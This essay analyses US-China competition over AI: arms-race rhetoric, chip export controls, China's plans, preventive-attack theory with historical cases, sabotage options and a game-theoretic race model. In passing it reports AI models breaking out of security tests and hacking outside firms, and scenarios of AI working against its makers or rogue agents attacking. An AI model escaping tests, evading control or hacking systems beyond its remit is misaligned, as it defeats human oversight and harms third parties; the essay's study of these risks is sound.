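|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | US intelligence officials | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | US Senate | American firms would fall behind Chinese ones | Few restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
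| Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI | House Armed Services subcommittee | China was spending three times as much on AI | Faster military adoption and a larger Pentagon AI budget |
| A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Californians | A state bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No mandatory safety testing before release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | White House | American AI has to prevail over the Communist Party's | Faster data center construction and looser copyright rules for training data |

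Altman's audience was not convinced. One official concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch."

Most of these speakers wanted the government to spend more or regulate less, although people usually associate exceptional measures with a government taking more power, as when it censors the press in wartime. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the language of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both said that America had to beat China. Once both parties accept that goal, anyone who proposes a safety rule has to show that it won't make the country lose the race.

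### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense and technology circles noticed at once. Booz Allen, a defense contractor, and a Washington think tank sponsored an article that compared the moment to the space race. Even someone who expected AI to spread gradually, without superintelligence, had reason to worry, because a rival that led a major industry would be richer and better armed.

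Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired. According to Ding and Dafoe, its first report, in 2019, supported export controls on chipmaking machines. Its final report, in 2021, called for more federal research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the armed forces and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking machines. Most of these recommendations assume gradual diffusion, since research funding and military reform take years to produce results. Export controls could be useful in either a long competition or a short race.

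In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department said it wanted to keep China from using them to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible."

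None of these reasons requires a fast takeoff, but some of the people behind the controls had probably considered one. Transformer cites reporting that traces much of the work to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so public excitement over chatbots can't explain them.

After ChatGPT, the idea spread among senior officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials came back to China. The expectation of a rapid takeoff is clearest in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, though the commission only advises Congress. *U.S. China Competition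 in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the same commission, argues more broadly that China is funding programs to dominate several technologies, including batteries and biotechnology, which would still matter if AGI never came.

### The turn to selling American technology

President Trump still described AI as a race but changed the policy. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong." If no one is about to build AGI, denying China chips is less urgent, and the United States can gain influence by selling its technology as widely as possible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own.

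Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the administration's July 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race," for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. The plan's title suits a fast takeoff better than its contents do. The plan calls for exporting American systems, building infrastructure, removing regulations and buying more AI for the government, and most of these measures would bring benefits over a long competition. A foreign official who read only the speeches would expect a sprint to superintelligence and could miss the export policy's focus on selling American AI abroad.

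The disagreement over chips depends heavily on the time allowed. Suppose that without controls China would import 80 units of computing power a year and make 20 itself, with its own output growing by 20% a year. Controls stop the imports, but they push Chinese companies to expand their output by 50% a year. After four years, China's annual supply is

With controls: 20 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 101

Without controls: 80 + 20 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 121

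A year later it is 152 with controls and 130 without. Someone who expects a takeoff within three years would consider the controls a success, while someone who expects a competition lasting decades might think they had backfired. If the controls raised China's growth only to 25%, the crossover would take eleven years.

Four years after substantial export controls began, Chinese companies still had far less computing power than American ones and relied heavily on foreign chips. This suggests that controls can delay a rival by years, but it does not show how much they have sped up the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

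On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a run of serious safety failures, including cases in which AI systems hacked outside companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding," which means no court can enforce it. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

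The accord's name is weak evidence that Washington now expects superintelligence, because an executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence," including a chatbot that answers questions about taxes. An analyst in Beijing who counted mentions of superintelligence in American documents would find a sudden surge even if American forecasts had not changed.

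The accord doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, since outside audits are useful whether progress takes months or decades. But a voluntary agreement gives the government much less control than it would want if it expected a signatory to gain a decisive strategic advantage within a year or two.

### China's plans for adoption

China's published plans mostly treat AI as a general-purpose technology. According to Transformer, the AI+ initiative, the country's most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to use AI across industry, help the economy and ease the problems of an aging population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," which commits the country to very little. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

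The usual Chinese term for AGI can also be translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," so an official who uses it may mean AI that is useful in many industries rather than AI that is smarter than people. Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who heads an AGI institute in Beijing, believes it will need a body and experience of the physical world.

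China treats AI as a security matter. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reported that a September 2025 safety framework from China's internet regulator called for protecting "national sovereignty, security, and development interests" and warned that AI could spread disinformation and threaten social stability. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the technology contest between great powers among six threats to China, alongside terrorism and espionage. According to Trivium China (2026), Chen said the war between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States.

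These fears are about political stability, foreign spies and AI on the battlefield. A government can have them without believing that one laboratory will soon decide the balance of power.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Chinese officials and state media began to discuss loss of control over AI more openly in 2026. That July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the incident on America's preference for market-led development but rejected the idea that countries should stop developing AI.

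The journal itself went further on November 16. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing wrote that in an "intelligence explosion," AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

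The warning takes up only a few lines of a long essay. Qing Yuan writes much more about poor countries' lack of computing power and the slow pace of international rulemaking, and accuses "certain countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter and using it as a tool of power. Qing Yuan blames their repeated export controls for splitting the global AI industry and destroying the trust that great powers need to discuss military AI or assess risks together, and recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. The essay supports keeping AI under human control but does not call for slowing it down.

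Eleven days later, the journal's website published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which reprinted the part of the essay with the warning but not the complaint about export controls. The editors evidently thought the warning worth repeating, but the reprint is weak evidence of a change in government policy. As jacquesthibs notes, the essay may express only the journal's view. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

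Other evidence suggests that the essay's concern was more widely shared. In September, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a recent Chinese safety framework which says that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. But Thorbecke also reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese officials could easily believe both that advanced AI is dangerous and that Americans are exaggerating the danger for their own benefit.

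### What outsiders know about Beijing and AGI

Outsiders know what China's plans emphasize, but not what its leaders expect in private, whether they have a secret program, or what they would do if an American company suddenly pulled far ahead. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Zhipu has said that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are beginning to take AGI, but not superintelligence, seriously.

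The silence about AGI in China's plans is weak evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% suspicion that Beijing has a secret AGI program. A plan for industrial adoption would probably leave the program out, say with an 80% chance if it exists. If there is no program, there is a 95% chance that the plan says nothing about AGI. Reading the plan then lowers the suspicion only slightly:

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

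China's use of its chips is more informative. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that the government had made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a large state program would probably require. If analysts had only a 30% chance of missing such an effort, finding none would further lower their estimate of the probability of a program, to about 10%. But they could be more likely to miss it if the program used rented data centers abroad, and China could still start a program later.

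### Whether companies sold Washington a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors argue in *When the chips are down* (2026) that technology companies helped create the story of an AI race with China and used it to get what they wanted. In earlier writing that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race for global dominance largely "a fiction," since a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this account, the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

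There is strong evidence that companies promoted the view of AI as strategic. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry and that several senators then took up the theme. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that treating AGI as a security matter lets companies shape policy to protect their position. It cites Stargate, a $500 billion data center project that Trump endorsed.

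It is harder to show that officials believed the story because companies told it. Senators had other reasons to worry about China and might have made the same speeches if different witnesses had testified. China did issue a plan in 2017, and the intelligence official was skeptical of Altman's sales pitch.

The chip controls are the best evidence that officials made up their own minds about China, because companies would have been unlikely to push for a policy that hurt some of the richest among them. The controls cost Nvidia sales in China, and the company called controls "misguided." A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tightening them.

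Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors could answer that the industry is divided. Anthropic wanted tighter controls and was closer to the Biden administration's views, while Nvidia was closer to those of Trump's advisers. The commission that supported controls from 2019 also had many members from industry. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials whom Transformer links to the controls, later spoke for Anthropic on a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast. His job at an AI company shows how closely officials and companies are connected, though it does not show that he was serving the company's interests years earlier.

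One of the paper's co-authors wrote the Transformer article presenting its case, and another is Transformer's editor. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded research organizations that shaped Biden's policy. This makes its criticism of that network more credible than a competitor's would be, though it is still one side's account.

Companies probably had the most influence over domestic rules and military contracts, where they asked for specific things and often got them. They seem to have had less influence over the first chip controls. But officials can be wrong about what is strategic even without pressure from companies. When Washington limited machine tool imports in the 1980s, the American industry was too fragmented to lobby effectively. National security concerns drove the policy, yet it protected many tools that were not strategic.

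China plainly competes with the United States in AI and wants to lead, but there is much less public evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence first.

### Whether security fears speed AI up or slow it down

Governments that treat AI as a security matter often speed up their own AI development. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the 2025 US action plan cut regulations to help the country win the AI race. Security fears can also lead a government to slow a rival's progress, as US chip controls have slowed China's. A government may do both at once, so the effect on global AI progress depends on whether the gains at home are larger than the delay abroad.

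China's response makes the effects of chip restrictions harder to predict. A Chinese government that cannot rely on foreign chips has more reason to fund domestic production, even if it has no interest in AGI. Its leaders may also conclude that American officials know something about superintelligence that they don't. If China then started the program those officials had feared, their fears would seem justified, even though the restrictions may have helped cause it.

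Security fears can slow safety work even when nobody intends it. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington released its 2025 action plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance." A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Export controls create a similar problem for American advocates of a slowdown, because Chinese officials who have spent years trying to get around those controls will suspect that a proposed limit on AI is more of the same.

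A government could also use security powers to slow its own companies. Rules that keep advanced AI out of foreign hands could require companies to report large training runs or keep a dangerous model off the market. But a president who had won those powers by promising to beat China would struggle to use them for a pause, especially if officials could not tell whether China was pausing too.

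## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

No government has openly started a war to keep a rival from getting ahead in AI. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States. Estimates of how likely a war over AI is therefore depend on theory, older cases in which leaders feared a rival's growing power, and role-played crisis exercises. This evidence is better at showing when an attack becomes tempting than how often one would happen.

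### A motive and a failure of deterrence

Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that competition over AI causes a war only if two things happen. National leaders must first acquire a motive for using force, such as fear for their state's survival or a belief that nobody can beat them. Deterrence must then fail, meaning that those leaders decide an attack is a good idea despite its likely consequences. Most discussions of AI and war are about motives, but Mueller concentrates on deterrence because many states have hated and feared each other without fighting, especially in the past 80 years.

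China's leaders might never have a motive to attack. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, steal the results, and count on China being better at putting them to use. Bombing the laboratories would then destroy what China wanted to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives leaders on both sides another reason for calm, arguing that the first army to use AGI would gain less than people expect because its opponents would adapt and decisive victories over great powers are hard to achieve.

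If leaders acquire a motive to attack, they may start a war they expect to go badly if they think the alternative is worse. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

Large attacks are easier to deter than small ones. Mueller expects American nuclear and conventional forces to deter an attack large enough to cripple the American AI industry, which would take much more than a few precise strikes. China's smaller nuclear force protects its AI industry in much the same way. But neither country could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for minor sabotage, and neither knows exactly how much damage the other would tolerate.

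### Why a monopolist might be the one to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask how governments would behave if rapid progress toward AGI continued. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND version of their study, which gives four variables that affect the risk of a preventive attack:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect, including how fast it will be and how long it will last
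- how well an attack would work
- how much the attack would cost
- whether leaders think that a war with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway

The last variable helps explain why Washington would not bomb a British laboratory that was about to build AGI. The speed of AI progress matters most for the first variable. According to the study, slow diffusion should make an attack less likely.

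After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. One reason is that leaders would have to believe several things at once. They would have to think that AGI was about to shift power permanently, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies who wanted to destroy them, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war. If each belief had a 50% chance and the four were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 6%. In practice, a leader who held the first belief might find the others easier to accept. If each of the other three then had a 70% chance, the total would rise to about 17%:

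0.5 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.17

These percentages are invented, and Burdette and Demelash's "low" is a judgment based on reasoning about cases, not a measured frequency.

More surprisingly, they also think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. RAND's version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general. Most of the debate, including the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is about a lagging state that attacks before it is too late, and it is less obvious why a state that already has a monopoly would start a war.

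A monopolist can be a declining state too, since its advantage will shrink once its rival builds AGI. It also knows that AGI is possible, whereas a lagging state has to act on a forecast. Above all, the monopolist is more likely to win. The worked example of preventive war shows how much this matters. Suppose that war costs 0.5 a year and that either state's chance of winning will fall by 40 points within a year. A lagging state that starts with an even chance gains nothing by fighting now (0.5 − 0.5 = 0), so it waits. A monopolist that starts with a 90% chance does much better by fighting:

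Fight now: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

Wait: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

The monopolist would prefer to wait only if the losses from war were at least 0.8, so this reasoning applies mainly to a monopolist that thinks it can avoid nuclear retaliation.

A monopoly on AGI might also end before the country holding it could use it in a war. If China stayed about six months behind, the United States would have six months to recognize its monopoly, plan a war and equip its armed forces with the new AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can observe a clear moment when AGI arrives. Washington might then not realize that it had been ahead until China had caught up.

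Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance that China would both fear an American superintelligence and delay American AI by at least six months. Burdette and Demelash call war unlikely. But Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, so both could be right if most attacks stayed below the level of war.

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, takes the RAND study to imply that leaders need to understand how powerful AI could become, but that those who take this most seriously may also be the most willing to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. He admits that Washington has limited influence over this, because companies seeking investment have good reason to exaggerate.

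### Five earlier decisions

Before the First World War, German leaders feared that Russia might be too strong to defeat by about 1917. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by that year and was using French loans to build railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany could still win a war but might not be able to in two or three years, and that he wanted a policy that would bring about war soon. The foreign minister refused, but after the Austrian archduke was assassinated that June, the government backed Austria-Hungary despite a high risk of war with Russia.

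The Germans expected the balance to shift over about three years, which is also Tom Davidson's median estimate for an AI takeoff. But soldiers and railway lines are much easier to count than improvements in a rival's algorithms, and Germany did not face nuclear retaliation.

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest precedent for Burdette and Demelash's more dangerous case. American leaders knew that a Soviet bomb would eventually put their cities at risk. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman's government never adopted this policy. NSC-68, a review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected preventive war on the grounds that atomic bombing probably would not make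 the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

American officials were also badly wrong about how much time they had. In July 1949 intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. It tested one the next month. A government that expects its monopoly to last another four years has less reason to hurry, and the government of an AI company's home country could make the same mistake. The case is only partly reassuring because the American monopoly was not decisive, with only about 50 atomic bombs in the arsenal in mid-1948. If AI allowed a country to disarm its rival without heavy losses, only the moral objection in NSC-68 would still apply.

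In the early 1960s, American leaders feared that nuclear weapons would make Mao's China more aggressive. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. State Department analysts argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very little. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

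In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it began border talks with China in October.

Both superpowers could wait because China was far behind them and its nuclear arsenal would take many years to grow. The State Department also had time to study the danger and conclude that officials were exaggerating it. A state whose AI rival was six months behind and improving quickly would not have that time. The case therefore resembles gradual diffusion more than a fast takeoff.

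In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's survival, and he wanted to strike before the reactor was fueled because bombing it later could spread radioactive material. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

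An attacker might feel a similar deadline with AI. A data center is easy to find while it is training a model, but the company can copy the finished model to many other places, so a strike would accomplish much less after training ended. An attack could also lead the victim to hide its next project. In most other ways, Osiraq is a poor comparison. It was a single site in a country without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have many data centers and can destroy each other's cities.

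The strikes on Iran in June 2025 are the most recent case. Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and Israel's government said it had to act before Iran could build a bomb. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building one. Israel attacked on June 13, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after warning of the attack, and a ceasefire followed. Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years, and by March 2026 Iran was at war with the United States and Israel again.

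President Trump ordered the attack even though his intelligence agencies did not think Iran had decided to build a weapon. A rival's large AI training run could likewise frighten a government into attacking, even if the run were purely commercial. But the United States could expect limited retaliation from Iran, which it could not expect from China.

### What famous cases leave out

Four of the five cases concern nuclear weapons, and both attacks on nuclear programs were against countries that had no nuclear weapons yet. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and none suffered an air strike on its weapons program before finishing its first bomb. Governments sometimes considered attacking them, as the United States did with China, but decided against it.

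Historians write more about crises than about the many times when one state grew stronger and its neighbors did little. This can make preventive attacks seem much more common than they are. Suppose ten out of 100 large shifts in power led to an attack. If people remember all ten of them but only ten of the 90 peaceful shifts, the rate of attack will seem to be 50% instead of 10%.

Some omissions could bias the record the other way. A state that gives up a weapons program because it fears an attack leaves no crisis to study, and successful sabotage might look like an accident for decades. The cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often states attack, but they are more useful as evidence of what leaders consider. In these five cases, leaders attacked programs only when they expected to survive the retaliation fairly easily.

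### A story and some exercises

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fast takeoff month by month. Chinese spies steal a powerful model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The US president responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its data centers from outside networks. Both countries move military forces near Taiwan, and American officials later prepare plans to bomb Chinese data centers.

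A decision by a committee of company and government officials, rather than these plans, determines how the story ends. The committee learns that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against its makers and has to decide whether to slow down. The main argument for carrying on is that China is only a few months behind. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, which calls the scenario "speculative science fiction," describes its two endings. In "Slowdown," safety rules lead to an AGI that benefits people enormously. In "Race," AI ends up dominating the galaxy.

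Neither ending includes a major war between the United States and China, although the story contains nearly everything that could lead to one. The writers chose what each government would do, so the story shows what some well-informed people who expect a fast takeoff find plausible, but not how likely any of it is.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants make some of the choices. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser, who runs the meeting. The participants, who need no preparation, learn about a crisis, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president, then repeat the process after the situation changes. RAND's Rich Girven describes the exercises as a way to get structured feedback on a subject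 that is still largely speculative.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first round, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for direct government support because its AI has crossed a threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

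Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American progress, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an agreement with Beijing.

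This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that beliefs about AGI affect the risk of attack, but an aggressive response need not involve military force. The exercises also can't show whether these beliefs came first, because participants who were already suspicious of China may have found it easier to believe that losing the race would be disastrous. The designers could test this by telling some groups that the winner's advantage would be permanent and others that it would last six months, and comparing their advice.

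Participants had trouble judging the company's claim, and they wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether a first-mover advantage was real. A president deciding whether to take a serious military risk might face the same problem, because the decision could depend on a technical question that officials lacked the expertise to answer.

Running more role-plays would not remove their limits. Participants don't risk losing a city or an election if their advice is bad, and the exercises last two hours, while a real crisis would last much longer. The participants all play American officials, so their choices are little evidence of how Chinese leaders would act. Smith and colleagues intend the exercises to identify the information, abilities and plans that the government lacks, which is a more realistic aim than predicting what a president would do.

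### An American proposal to plan for strikes

Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, brought the question into public debate in August 2026. The CNAS report recommends a practice exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from getting AGI. The options include diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centers that train and run China's systems. Wilkins (2026) covered the proposal under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, which made strikes sound like the main point.

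The report treats strikes on a rival's AI as a last resort. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, it calls them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal China's AGI if China develops it first. This would often be a better plan than a strike, because stealing the system would carry less risk of nuclear war and the United States couldn't copy a system it had destroyed.

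In September, the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang (华侨网, 2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report on an online event. At the event, Stokes said that the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The arms analyst William Hartung responded that striking data centers because of how China might use them later would be extremely reckless. The site acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing such attacks so openly would poison the atmosphere.

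This reaction shows the difficulty of planning in public. A government that has never thought about an attack on AI facilities may make worse decisions in a crisis than one that has studied the risks. But Chinese officials who read about the exercise can't be sure it is meant to discover why an attack would be a bad idea. They might hide or fortify their data centers, which would make American analysts more suspicious of what was inside.

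### Sabotage that stops short of war

A government that wants to slow its rival's AI has options between doing nothing and bombing data centers. Delaney lists several kinds of attack in order of severity, starting with cyberattacks on training runs. The next is anonymous sabotage, such as paying criminals in the United States to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a data center's connection to the power grid. The more severe attacks are repeated assassinations of AI researchers, missile strikes, and finally nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics over a wide area. Delaney considers the severe attacks much less likely than the mild ones.

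Covert attacks take fewer resources than invasions, which weakens the usual methods of deterrence. A country can discourage an invasion by making it unlikely to succeed, because an invasion takes a lot of resources to attempt. Mueller points out that if an attack takes almost none, the attacker has little reason not to try even when the chances are poor. If slowing a rival is worth 50 times the resources a cyberattack uses, even a 3% chance of success makes the attack worth attempting, provided there is no retaliation.

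Retaliation is a weaker threat too, because the victim has to know whom to punish:

expected penalty = chance of being identified × chance of retaliation × harm from retaliation

To use invented numbers, a missile strike might bring certain identification, a 90% chance of retaliation and harm of 500. Sabotage might bring a 30% chance of identification, a 50% chance of retaliation and harm of 20:

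Missile strike: 1 × 0.9 × 500 = 450

Sabotage: 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3

If success was worth only 50, a missile strike would be a very bad choice even if it was sure to work. Sabotage with a 20% chance of success would be worthwhile, because its average gain of 10 would exceed its cost of 1 plus its expected penalty of 3. If better investigation raised the chance of identifying the attacker to 90%, the expected penalty would rise to 9 and the attacker would only break even. This is why Mueller thinks the ability to identify attackers is worth having whichever strategy a country adopts.

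A government might have to repeat small attacks for years to make much difference. Creating doubt might be more effective. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to trust their own AI with military tasks. The bluff would take very little effort, and the company training the AI could spend months looking for code that did not exist.

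Sabotage has preceded open attacks as well as replaced them. In 1979 saboteurs damaged parts for Iraq's Osiraq reactor still in France, and in 1980 an assassin killed an Egyptian scientist working on Iraq's program. Most accounts blame Israel for both. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and assassins later killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. These operations may have delayed open attacks by years, but they did not prevent them.

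Governments would find it harder to judge who was responsible for an attack if AI systems could attack on their own. In Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercise, which RAND ran four times, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government can't tell who is behind it. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. A government that had already retaliated against China would have started a conflict over an attack China did not carry out.

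In 2026, AI models from several American companies broke into real outside systems during security tests. If one of them had broken into a Chinese laboratory, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the American company when it said the break-in was an accident. They might reasonably have doubted it, since the company would have said the same thing if Washington had ordered the attack.

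The risk would be greatest if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, whatever it thought about AGI. Delaney adds that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once a war had begun. Leaders who would never start a war over AI might still destroy a rival's data centers during one, particularly if they expected it to be their last chance.

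## Whether the shared danger restrains rivals

A government that considers bombing a rival's data centers usually fears that the rival will build superintelligence and use it. A fast takeoff could also end in loss of control, and an AI system that nobody can correct would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war partly because both would have lost it. Fear of losing control of AI might restrain the United States and China in a similar way. Or each might try to build superintelligence first because it believes the other will continue regardless.

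### One race at three levels of risk

Suppose winning the race to superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, losing it is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each state. If both states pause, each gets 0. If both race, they have equal chances of winning. These numbers and the risks below are illustrative.

If only one state races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, the two states can expect

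Racing alone: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Pausing while the rival races: 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5

If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out and only the catastrophe counts. A 10% risk then leaves each with −10. The same arithmetic gives very different advice at higher risks:

| Risk if one races / if both race | Both pause | Racing alone | Pausing while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
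|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% / 20% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Race only if the rival races |
| 15% / 30% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At 5% and 10%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had paused. At 15% and 20%, they are in an assurance game, in which each will pause if it is sure the other will. At 15% and 30%, each will pause without that assurance.

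Two thresholds separate these cases. Racing alone beats a joint pause only if its risk is below about 9%. If the rival is already racing, joining in is better than pausing when

risk if both race < 10% + 0.9 × risk if only the rival races

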